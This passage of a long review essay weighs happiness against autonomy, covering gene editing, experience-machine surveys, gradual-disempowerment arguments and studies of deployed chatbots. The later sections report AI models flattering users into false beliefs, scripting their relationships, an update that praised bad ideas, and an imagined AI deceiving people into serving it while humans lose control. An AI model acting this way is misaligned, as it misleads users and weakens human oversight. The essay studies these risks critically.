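Doctors already edit some patients' genes. Regulators first approved an editing treatment for sickle cell disease in 2023, and in 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby's rare liver disease with an edit designed for him alone. Doctors can edit blood cells outside the body, and the liver readily takes up injected particles. The brain is much harder to reach. Editing an embryo avoids that difficulty but changes every tissue and all later generations. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited embryos in 2018 to try to make twin girls resistant to HIV. The edits didn't match the natural mutation he was trying to copy, and a court sent him to prison.

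### Gene drives in wild animals

A gene drive spreads by copying itself. It carries instructions for cutting the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut using the drive as a template. An animal with one copy then passes the drive to nearly all its young instead of half. Kyrou and colleagues (2018) released such a drive among caged malaria mosquitoes, where it made females infertile and wiped out the populations within 7 to 11 generations. The method has proved harder to use in mammals. In mice, Grunwald and colleagues (2019) found that the copying worked only in females, and at best about 72% of the time.

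If someone released a perfect gene drive into a large population at 0.1% of the relevant gene copies, its share would roughly double each generation at first and reach about 98% after twelve generations. That would take four years in mice with three generations a year. In elephants, at about 25 years a generation, it would take three centuries, which is closer to Pearce's own forecast for ending suffering than to the pace of an intelligence explosion. A superintelligence could design the drive quickly, but it would still have to wait for the animals to breed unless it treated each one individually.

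Pearce would also need a gene that reduces misery without making animals worse at surviving, and no one has found one yet. Mice without a working FAAH gene respond less to heat and to some kinds of inflammation, but nobody knows whether they are happier. In the wild, a mouse that notices its injuries late is likely to die sooner. A gene drive can spread a harmful trait for a while, but any animal with a mutation that blocks the drive would then have more surviving offspring, and the resistance would spread.

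AI has so far helped mainly with the early stages of this kind of research. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps chemists design drugs. Its AlphaGenome, released in 2025, predicts how changes in DNA affect gene activity, including changes outside the genes themselves, such as the FAAH-OUT deletion. Mikaeili and colleagues had to study that deletion by editing cells one region at a time. Good predictions could help researchers choose which edits to try first, but AI can't yet predict how a person with the edit will feel at forty or whether she will notice when she is being burned.

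## Surveys and vignette studies: what people say they would choose

A higher set-point is not yet available, so researchers have asked people what they would do if offered one. Many of these studies use Nozick's experience machine. Philosophers long assumed that nearly everyone would refuse the machine, and would do so because they value reality. Surveys can test both assumptions.

### Waking up inside the machine

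In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's question by asking people whether they would leave a simulated life rather than enter one. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a stranger comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to leave it. Among undergraduates who had never studied philosophy, 54% wanted to leave when they were told nothing about their real lives. When told they would wake up in a maximum-security prison, 13% did. When told they would wake up as multimillionaire artists in Monaco, only 50% did.

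If people cared about reality as much as Nozick supposed, most should have left, at least for a life in Monaco. De Brigard thinks status quo bias explains why so many stayed, even though their current life was virtual. When he told participants that life outside was nothing like the life they had known, 59% chose to stay.

The groups had only 24 students each, though, according to *Experience Machine Experiments*, a set of conference slides (Weijers 2018). With so few people, a result of 54% is compatible with a true figure anywhere between about a third and three quarters. The 13% comes from the prison scenario, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports it as if it were the answer to the reversed question in general.

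Dan Weijers, a philosopher in New Zealand, had already run a larger set of experiments for *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). He gave Nozick's own scenario to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 (84%) preferred reality. He then rewrote it in stages. Removing distracting details raised acceptance of the machine by 16 percentage points, and asking students to decide for a stranger called Boris raised it by another 12.

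The last version also made neither option the status quo. Boris learns that he has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must choose one permanently, and he will not remember choosing. Of 77 students, 54.5% said the machine would be best for him.

Weijers changed how his scenario described choice. In the 2011 version, people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions", and 60% of 124 students recommended it. In the later version, people only felt as if they made such decisions. Support was six points lower, a difference that could easily arise by chance between two groups of students. Anyone who thinks real choice matters enormously would have expected a bigger drop, though the students may have overlooked the wording, which was only half a sentence in a long scenario.

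### Why people refuse

Some people refuse the machine because they don't accept the terms of the thought experiment. They worry, for example, that the machine will break down. Weijers also asked his students to explain their answers, and he judged that 34% of those who refused Nozick's machine had rejected part of the scenario and another 10% had added something alarming to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the 10% includes people who called the machine unnatural, although its artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

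Setting all these answers aside would still leave about 37 refusals and 13 acceptances, so roughly three quarters would prefer reality. This assumes that the people who accepted understood the scenario perfectly. Disbelief alone therefore doesn't explain why most people say no.

Attachment to other people explains more. The philosopher Basil Smith argued that De Brigard's participants might have stayed in the machine to avoid losing everyone they knew, not out of mere bias. In his 2018 study, Weijers asked 140 American adults to imagine being offered a permanent place in a machine that served one person and simulated improved versions of their friends. When asked what would be best for them, ignoring the effects on others, 42% said they should accept. In the scenario given to a separate group of 101, all their family and friends had already accepted machines of their own, and 68% said they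 should accept.

Nobody in either group would have met a real friend inside the machine, but the second group had nobody left outside to stay for. A woman who refuses to enter because her sister is outside has a good reason other than valuing reality in the abstract.

Weijers also found that people who had recently felt depressed were more willing to enter the machine, as were people interested in virtual reality. People with higher overall scores on a questionnaire about flourishing were less willing, but among people whose other answers on it were similar, those with more rewarding relationships were more willing. He tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these links may be due to chance. Still, it would not be surprising if the worst-off found the machine most attractive, and they are the people Pearce most wants to help.

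### When both lives are equally pleasant

In Weijers's last scenario, the machine offers far more pleasure than reality. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that someone could value reality and still recommend the machine if she thought enough pleasure outweighed it. De Brigard's results fit this, since many more people said they would stay in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco.

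Rowland therefore changed the story so that Boris would be exactly as happy in the machine as in real life. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said he should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

Critics object that Rowland gave people no way to answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 gave an explanation along those lines. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, raises a more serious difficulty, which he calls the freebie problem. A woman who is 95% sure that only pleasure matters should still recommend reality to Boris, because he gives up no pleasure by choosing it and gains something if she turns out to be wrong. She would therefore give the same answer as someone who thinks reality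 matters more than anything.

Rowland's result shows that hardly anyone is certain that reality is worthless, but it doesn't measure how much people value it. Weijers's result suggests that many people would give up reality for enough pleasure. In both scenarios, the machine takes away both reality and real decisions, so neither study can measure what people would give up to keep control of a life that was otherwise real.

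### Philosophers and ordinary language

The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked professional philosophers the same question. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 13% of the 1,642 who answered would enter the machine or leaned that way, 77% would not, and the rest gave other answers. The 13% looks similar to the 16% of students who accepted Nozick's version.

It's doubtful that the philosophers' answers deserve extra weight. The survey gave them only the words "Experience machine (would you enter?)", so each relied on whatever version of the scenario they remembered. Many had presumably learned as students that the right answer is no. In PhilPeople's *Editors' thoughts*, the organisers wonder whether they should have asked if entering is rational. A philosopher might believe that the machine would be best for her but refuse for the sake of her children.

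In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Guido Löhr compared philosophers with other people. Philosophers' answers to different versions of the scenario were only slightly more consistent than other people's. Among those who preferred reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others had ignored or embellished part of the scenario. One philosopher wrote of being unable to ignore "my husband and son".

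In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) argues that people refuse the experience machine out of risk aversion as well as status quo bias, and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. In *Happiness and Well-Being: Is It All in Your Head?*, Kneer and Haybron (2024) didn't use the machine, but asked people to judge lives that differed both in how they felt and in what was really going on. For about two thirds of participants, external facts made no difference to whether someone was happy. Those facts mattered more to whether someone had a good life, though feelings still mattered most. Ordinary people seem to separate happiness from well-being much as philosophers do.

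### A pill instead of a machine

In *Nozick's Experience Machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) asked people whether they would take a hypothetical pill every day for life. The pill would make almost all their experiences pleasant and cause no long-term harm. 53% accepted the pill, while 29% accepted the experience machine.

The familiarity of pills may explain part of the difference. But the pill also leaves the person with the same house, job and husband, and doesn't deceive her about them. Buscicchi concludes that the two scenarios test different things. People may refuse the machine to stay in contact with reality, but that can't be why they refuse the pill. They may object instead to feeling delighted when something terrible has happened.

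This makes the pill much closer than the machine to Pearce's proposal, in which our engineered descendants would live in the real world and know what was happening in it. The match isn't exact, because Hindriks and Douven didn't specify whether pleasure would still rise and fall with events. A closer test would offer a pill that raised every mood by the same amount, so that a funeral would still feel worse than a wedding. Someone might accept this pill but refuse one that caused constant delight, or might refuse both because she thinks people should feel pain at a funeral.

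People may also feel that their moods are part of who they are. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, asked healthy young adults about drugs that would improve various abilities. They were much more reluctant to enhance traits they saw as fundamental to themselves, such as social comfort, than traits such as memory. But when an advertisement described a drug as enabling people to be themselves, the preference for less fundamental enhancements disappeared. A superintelligence that wanted people's consent could presumably be even more persuasive.

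### Happiness against other aims

Most real decisions involve more familiar trade-offs than one between happiness and reality. The economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones studied some of these in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012). In one scenario, they asked people which of two jobs would make them happier and which they would choose. One job paid $80,000 a year and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night. The other paid $140,000, but its awkward schedule allowed only six hours of sleep.

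The two answers matched in more than four cases out of five across their scenarios. When they differed, they usually did so in a consistent direction. For example, more people chose the better-paid job than expected it to make them happier. A sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and their families' happiness helped to predict what people chose, even after the economists allowed for how happy people expected to be. People seem to want control partly for its own sake, or at least for reasons other than the happiness they expect from it.

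People who choose a hypothetical job don't have to live with the result. In 2014, the same economists surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train, which would largely determine where they spent the next few years. The students again weighted some features of a post, such as its prestige, differently than their own predictions of happiness implied. Their predictions of how satisfied they would be with life matched their choices more closely than their predictions of how happy they would feel.

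In a separate 2014 study, Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Nichole Szembrot asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between small improvements in many aspects of life. Happiness and life satisfaction ranked high, along with family, health, security and freedom. A superintelligence that maximised only happiness would ignore most of what these people said they wanted.

People may not want as much happiness as they could have. In *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) asked more than 8,000 people in many countries to choose their ideal level of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and other goods if there were no practical limits. Many chose less than the maximum, especially in cultures that stress change and contradiction, as in parts of East Asia. Pearce can reply that people who have never felt better than +10 don't know what they are turning down. That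 is true, but their ignorance would also make their answers less reliable if they had chosen the maximum.

### Feeling free and feeling satisfied

If choice made people happy, a superintelligence that cared only about happiness would still have a reason to preserve choice. The World Values Survey asks people in dozens of countries to rate, from 1 to 10, how much freedom of choice and control they feel they have over how their lives turn out. Inglehart, Foa and colleagues (2008) used its results from 1981 to 2007 in *Development, Freedom, and Rising Happiness*. Happiness had risen in 45 of the 52 countries with enough data, which counts against the view that better circumstances never lastingly make a whole society happier. They argued that economic growth, democracy and tolerance had increased people's sense of free choice, which in turn had made them happier.

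*Happiness, Freedom and Control* (Verme, 2009) found that answers to the same question about freedom and control predicted life satisfaction better than income, health, employment or marriage did. But people rated their control and their life satisfaction in the same interview, and a cheerful person may rate everything highly. Following countries over time removes the effect of their permanent differences, but a growing economy could still raise both happiness and the sense of freedom without either causing the other.

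Experiments can separate these possibilities. The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin (1976) encouraged residents on one floor of a nursing home to make their own decisions, such as which night to watch a film, and gave each a plant to look after. On another floor, staff said they would take care of everything for the residents, including the plants. Within three weeks, the residents with more responsibility were happier and more active. But the study compared only two floors, so some other difference between them might explain the result.

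Richard Schulz, also in 1976, arranged for students to visit people in a retirement home. Some residents chose when the visits took place, and others were only told the times in advance. Both of these groups did better than residents whose visitors arrived unannounced, but those who had control did no better than those who had warning. A caretaker could therefore have produced the whole benefit here by announcing the visits, without letting residents make any decisions. A follow-up study found that both groups declined after the visits ended, so brief control may do little lasting good.

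### Handing decisions to AI

Few pollsters have asked people whether they would let AI run their lives in return for comfort or wealth. The Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), a survey of about 5,000 adults, comes fairly close. Roughly three quarters said they would let AI help them at least a little with everyday activities, but about six in ten wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. Most rejected any role for it in religious matters. People can accept help with everyday activities and still run their own lives, so these answers give no sign that Americans would give up control in return for good care.

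In a 2021 survey by IE University in Madrid, 51% of Europeans supported replacing some members of their national parliament with an algorithm. Most people had not yet used a chatbot at the time, and some respondents may have been expressing their opinion of politicians.

In experiments with real money, people will pay to stay in charge. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let participants bet on either their own answer to a quiz question or a partner's. The average participant sacrificed between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to bet on their own answer. This suggests that people value control but would give it up for a large enough gain, and a superintelligence could offer much more than 15%.

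The experience machine studies suggest how to ask the question properly. A survey could tell participants plainly about a society where they would have no illness, twice the income and the same friends, and where AI systems would decide people's careers and write the laws. Half the participants would imagine living as they do now and say whether they would move there. The other half would imagine having grown up there and say whether they would leave. If most people in both halves chose to stay where they were, habit would explain their answers better than any view about self-government.

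### What preferences can settle

On a desire theory, what people want is direct evidence of what is good for them. If 53% want the pill and 47% do not, the pill would benefit the first group and, other things being equal, not the second. A superintelligence that followed the theory should offer the pill to everyone without forcing anyone to take it. But acceptance of the machine rose from 16% to 54.5% as Weijers changed the story, so a desire theorist also has to say which version reveals what people really want.

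On other theories of well-being, surveys are weak evidence. Most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that someone who doesn't care about money is making a mistake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a better argument, that so many people value reality because it is valuable, and that this is the best explanation. The argument fails if habit, disbelief and loyalty to friends explain people's answers just as well, and they do explain many of them. A hedonist need not be troubled if people would refuse bliss, nor a perfectionist if people would give up self-government for comfort.

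Surveys cannot reveal what altered minds would want. De Brigard's students had lived ordinary lives, yet about half of them wanted to stay in the machine when they imagined that they had always been there. Someone who had lived at +90 since birth would probably refuse to come down to +2, just as many people at +2 refuse to go up. Her refusal might show that her life was better, or only that she had adapted to it, like Elster's fox. We could not tell which by asking her or by surveying people today.

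## Observations of deployed AI systems: do satisfied users keep their own judgement?

People could lose control of their lives without any change to their brains. If AI systems came to make better decisions than people do, they might care for people so well, and make life so pleasant, that nobody would want to start deciding for themselves again. People already hand some decisions to chatbots, so researchers can look for early signs of this loss of control.

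Researchers can already test whether people who are pleased with an AI system still think for themselves. But no society has yet handed its large decisions to AI, so the prediction that one will do so rests on economic and political argument.

### How people could hand over control

Humanity could lose its influence without any machine seizing power, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Their argument has six steps:

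1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
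5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company with more economic power, for example, can influence the laws that regulate it.
6. People may end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and in the extreme case unable to survive.

Most of this depends on the value of human work. A state funded by taxes from workers needs them to be healthy and reasonably cooperative. If it could be funded by taxes from AI companies instead, it would have much less reason to listen to its citizens.

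People might notice this and refuse to delegate, but Kulveit and colleagues expect those who refuse to lose out to competitors. Suppose two firms start at the same size. One lets AI systems make every decision and grows by 20% a year, while the other waits for human approval and grows by 10%. After thirty years the cautious firm is 17 times its original size and its owners are rich, but they have little influence because it does less than 7% of the two firms' combined business.

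In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may remain wealthy while machines make more and more of the economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford basic necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Only the relative kind resembles good care, and the argument gives no reason to expect it to last, because the process that removes people's influence also removes the economic incentive to keep them comfortable. The argument therefore gives more support to the claim that people would lose choice than to the claim that they would be happy. Their happiness would need some other source, such as a welfare system that survives the change or machines that care about people.

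*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual accounts like this one assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The people losing influence might interrupt it. People who lose their jobs will still be able to vote for some time, and they could require human approval by law, which would remove the advantage of firms that skip it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. Nobody knows which side would move faster, but an intelligence explosion would give voters less time.

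### A benevolent guardian

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, assumes that machines care about people but argues that people would lose their autonomy anyway. He compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a guardian takes charge of someone who cannot look after her own interests. As AI becomes smarter, people let it decide more because their own decisions turn out worse than its decisions. Institutions then start to prefer AI's decisions to theirs. People who no longer practise critical thinking become worse at it, and so depend on AI even more.

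Krook holds that no reward can compensate for this loss. His main example is the happy slave. Defenders of slavery in the American South claimed that slaves were content, and visitors from the North remarked on their singing. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery, wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. Krook concludes that people without freedom cannot be truly happy.

The example of slavery gives us good reason to distrust a superintelligence's reports about how contented the beings in its care are. But if the slaves were miserable, they never received the happiness that was supposed to compensate them for their lost freedom. To test Krook's claim, we would need a person who is both unfree and really happy, and he denies that such a person could exist. Slavery also involved violence and the sale of children, so a hedonist can condemn it without valuing autonomy.

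Krook also says that it becomes illogical for people to decide for themselves once AI decides better. This cannot be right if autonomy is worth more than any reward, because someone who makes her own bad decision keeps her autonomy, which is worth more than what she loses. He could reply that he is only predicting what people will do, and that they are often eager to give up liberty for convenience. Some are, but the average participant in the control premium experiment gave up earnings to keep control of a decision.

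### Comfort and control in the 2026 debate

In a Harvard lecture in autumn 2026, which he published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball of OpenAI describes a "silent consensus" in the AI industry. He says many people in the industry believe, but seldom state, that humans will inevitably give up their place as the main actors in world affairs. Each decision to delegate to AI can make sense by itself, but together these decisions could leave people very comfortable and no longer in control.

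Ball rejects this future on the grounds that humans built civilisation and that a citizen does not lose her rights because her neighbour has better judgement. By the same principle, a patient who meets a threshold of competence can refuse her doctor's advice. Ball doesn't rely on the argument that AI lacks real understanding, which he thinks is already failing. Under his principle, it would be wrong for a machine to take control, but people could still give control away. Ball also finds it hard to describe how humans would stay in control alongside much more intelligent machines.

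He also considers the objection that nobody controls the world today, and answers that humans collectively still have primacy even though no single person or committee is in charge. That is true of humanity, but a nurse in Leeds already has almost no influence over the world economy and might not mind losing it. Her autonomy depends more on whether she can choose her own job and husband. She could still have those choices after humanity lost its primacy, and she could lose them under a small human elite that controlled the machines.

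In *Would You Press This Button?*, an October 2026 essay for The New York Times, the columnist Ezra Klein imagines a button that would make Americans richer than ever and give them new medicines and cheap energy. In return, China would race so far ahead that Americans could barely understand what was happening at the frontier, and they could never take back control. China stands in for AI in this scenario. Klein thinks control is inseparable from understanding. His father, a retired mathematician, learned that OpenAI's systems had solved in an afternoon two problems he had considered completely out of reach.

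Klein sees the same exchange in everyday life. Meta's assistant Muse, which had topped Apple's app charts for weeks, can read a user's email, calendar and bank accounts and then act for them. According to Fakti's *Artificial Intelligence Could Make Us Richer*, a news summary of his essay, its convenience depends on how much of their lives people let it into. A few weeks later, Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported. Such a handover could consist largely of steps that nobody would call a handover, such as sharing a calendar. Klein's button is misleading in this respect, because someone who presses it knows what they will lose and accepts it all at once. A society could reach the same result through millions of small conveniences, even if every member would refuse to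 press the button.

Gregory Stock, the futurist whose pill for the joy of discovery Yudkowsky refused, is more relaxed in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his 2026 book. He argues that AI would do best in the cold vacuum of space and has no reason to fight over the Earth's surface or to get rid of people who already work long hours building its power stations and chips. He imagines an AI that persuades humans that this work was their own idea.

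This offers some reassurance about survival, although data centres currently compete for land and electricity on Earth. It doesn't reassure us about autonomy, because the deceived servants are in the same position as the widower whose son lied to him. Stock also imagines an AI that lets people depend on it for a century and then switches itself off, leaving the world dark. He doesn't believe in such doomsday scenarios, but this one shows how dependence on a helper can become a form of domination.

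### When delegation gives people more choice

Handing over a task can also leave people with more control over their lives. A plumber who lets software prepare her tax return has more time for decisions she cares about. The widower could ask a chatbot to check the local crime figures, discover that his son had invented the burglaries, and choose freely among all five flats.

Fondacaro (2026), in *Would I Press the AI Button?*, replies to Klein that control has never depended on individual understanding. Hardly anyone understands the physics of an MRI scanner, but societies control scanners through licensing, regulation and liability. He thinks people's sense of autonomy depends much more on whether they have a real say at work, in health care and in public institutions than on who leads in mathematics, so AI could increase or reduce that sense. Merely making people feel heard is not enough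 for him, so a caretaker that gave people only the illusion of influence would not meet his standard.

Fondacaro's reply works as long as people in the institutions can check the machines. A regulator can withdraw a scanner because its staff can find out whether the scanner harms patients. If only another AI system could judge a medical AI, the regulator would have to rely on one AI to control another. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that institutions serve people largely because they need them, so Fondacaro cannot assume that institutions will keep serving them.

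He also argues that people can learn from superior machines. Shin and colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players over 71 years. After AI began to beat the best humans, the players' decisions improved significantly, and they tried more new moves, which became associated with better results. The players had a strong reason to learn because they had to choose their own moves in competition. A company whose software already sets its prices may have no reason to teach a manager to set them.

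### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Studies of chatbots measure satisfaction in different ways. A thumbs-up shows that a user approved of an answer or conversation, and an enjoyment rating shows how pleasant it felt. Neither shows how well the user's life is going, so researchers study that by asking about things like loneliness over several weeks. A user can score well on all of these measures and still have been misled, so studies need to measure judgement separately.

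*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 by Mrinank Sharma and three co-authors, is the largest study to compare approval with judgement. Sharma and Miles McCain worked at Anthropic, whose product they were studying, while Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The four call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. For example, if a developer wants to clear a forest near a woman's home, a chatbot could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, talk her out of caring about it, or write her a letter to the council that misstates her view.

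Losing a skill doesn't count by itself. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse off on this definition. Following someone else's advice doesn't count either, unless it leads the person to false beliefs or to choices that don't fit their values.

The definition of situational disempowerment covers capacity and manipulation better than it covers the options people have. It does not count a prisoner who understands her situation and acts on her own values within it, or people who are well cared for, know that machines are in charge and sincerely approve. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment is a more permanent and structural loss, so even a rate of zero on their measure would not rule it out.

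The researchers examined 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest for disempowerment on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test with only four levels. Transcripts rarely show what a user really values, so the grades mostly describe a risk of disempowerment. Some conversations also contained signs that disempowerment had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. To measure approval, the researchers used a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated.

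| What was distorted | Example | Signs it had happened (December sample) | Approval when the risk was moderate or severe | Approval when there were signs it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a user's suspicion that his colleagues are spying on him | 0.048% | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Claude rules on who is at fault in a couple's quarrel | None found | Above average | Well below average |
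| Actions | Claude writes a break-up message and the user sends it unchanged | 0.018% | Above average | Well below average |

Users whose beliefs had become distorted generally still gave favourable ratings. Most of them still held those beliefs, so they had no reason to complain. People who had sent a message written by Claude and then felt that "it wasn't me" gave much lower ratings. But the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify these cases, so the low ratings are partly a result of how they selected the cases.

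Severe risks were rare. The most common kind, risks to users' beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. These figures don't show how many people are affected, because the researchers couldn't link one person's conversations together. If every conversation carried an independent 0.076% risk, someone who had one conversation a day would have about a 24% chance of encountering a severe risk to their beliefs within a year, but the risk is probably concentrated among fewer people.

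Users had usually asked for the responses they got. Some returned dozens of times to ask for the exact wording of romantic messages and how many hours to wait before sending them. False beliefs came more often from Claude's flattering agreement with users than from fabrication. In the rated conversations, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from mid-2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. More vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide.

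The ratings are also limited evidence that users liked Claude's readiness to decide for them. Users rated whole conversations and never saw an alternative, so they may have liked something else. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer and which developers use to train chatbots. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over from the user, had it answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to select the best answers. The selected answers were about as disempowering as the rest. Training with such a model would not strongly push a chatbot towards taking over, at least on these prompts, but it would not reliably prevent this either.

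### Flattery, enjoyment and loneliness

Experiments can show whether flattery itself affects judgement. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, they compared flattering answers about personal conflicts with more critical ones. In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who received flattery became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the chatbot more, and were more willing to use it again.

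Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, had more than 3,000 people discuss political topics with chatbots that agreed or disagreed with them. People who talked to an agreeable chatbot became more extreme in their views and more certain of them. They also enjoyed the conversation more and tended to see the chatbot as unbiased. The researchers traced the extremity and certainty to the chatbot's one-sided facts, and the enjoyment to its validation of the user. If they are right, a chatbot could be warm towards people and still give them both sides, so a pleasant conversation need not damage their judgement.

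In April 2025, OpenAI gave user approval too much weight in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company later said had weakened another training signal that had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had thought the new version felt slightly wrong, but OpenAI released it because its scores looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it. The model then praised bad ideas, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced people's anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

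As in the models where a machine pursues an incomplete goal, approval rose at first while something the goal left out got worse. But this episode ended differently. People outside the company noticed the flattery and complained, and OpenAI still had the older version and could restore it.

Users' approval and enjoyment don't show whether chatbots improve their lives. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI that came closer to showing this. In the trial, 981 people used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They measured participants' loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

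The voices initially seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage faded among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness than freely chosen ones, but less dependence. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, depended on it more and spent less time with others. However, participants decided how much to use it, so heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have used it more. The trial didn't measure judgement, and because everyone in it had a chatbot, it can't show whether having one is better than having none.

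*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon and colleagues, 2025) tests chatbots rather than their users. It uses simulated requests to check whether a model asks clarifying questions, avoids manipulating people's values, corrects misinformation, leaves important decisions to the user, encourages learning and maintains social boundaries. Support for agency was low to moderate overall and varied widely between developers. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, so a good overall score does not rule out a serious weakness. More capable models did not consistently do better, which is evidence against expecting greater intelligence alone to make systems respect people's choices.

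### What developers tell their systems to do

Anthropic's new constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should give weight to people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes, without being paternalistic. Claude should respect a person's right to make decisions about her own life, including risky ones, though it may express concern. The constitution accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but someone who has said she wants to learn needs a different kind of help. The constitution also supports delegation, arguing that people who can finish more of their own projects are often better able to direct their lives.

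OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, puts more emphasis on serving users' own goals. It tells models not to flatter people, steer them towards the model's own agenda, or keep them talking for the sake of engagement. It also rules out using the models to undermine human autonomy. In October 2025, after the episode with GPT-4o, OpenAI added that its models should support people's relationships with others and not encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

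Neither document treats happiness as the only goal, so neither makes the mistake of ignoring autonomy. But Anthropic's approach to reliance requires Claude to judge what someone would want after reflection, which is a small version of the problem Yudkowsky faced when he tried to extrapolate humanity's wishes. If Claude judges badly, it may override a preference it should have respected. A model that served only users' stated goals would have the opposite problem. It would agree to make all of someone's decisions if she asked, even if she wouldn't want that after reflection.

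Written rules also don't guarantee that a system will follow them. Anthropic had published earlier principles for Claude when Sharma and colleagues found it scripting people's relationships. Both documents also mostly govern how a system treats the person using it. A chatbot could follow them perfectly with every manager who asks it to take over a department's decisions, while humans lose control of the economy as a whole.

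### From chatbots to superintelligence

Today's users can close the chat, ask a friend, or discover that the advice was bad, though they would have fewer chances to discover this with a better adviser. People who sent messages Claude wrote and regretted it often did so because the messages had led to arguments or rejection. If a superintelligence wrote a message that won a partner back, the sender would probably be delighted, even though the words would still not be her own. As systems improved, researchers would therefore find less regret, even if people were deciding less for themselves.

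The experiments on flattery may not apply to a superintelligence either. They show what happens when a system tells people what they want to hear, but a superintelligence that cared about people's well-being might be honest with them. If its users still lost judgement, it would be because they relied on advice that was nearly always right. None of these chatbot studies tested that, because none of the chatbots was that reliable.

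Professional Go is the closest comparison, since its players have spent years learning from programs that play far better than they do. Their own decisions improved, but the rules still required them to choose every move in a match themselves. A society well cared for by a superintelligence would have no such rule unless people made one.
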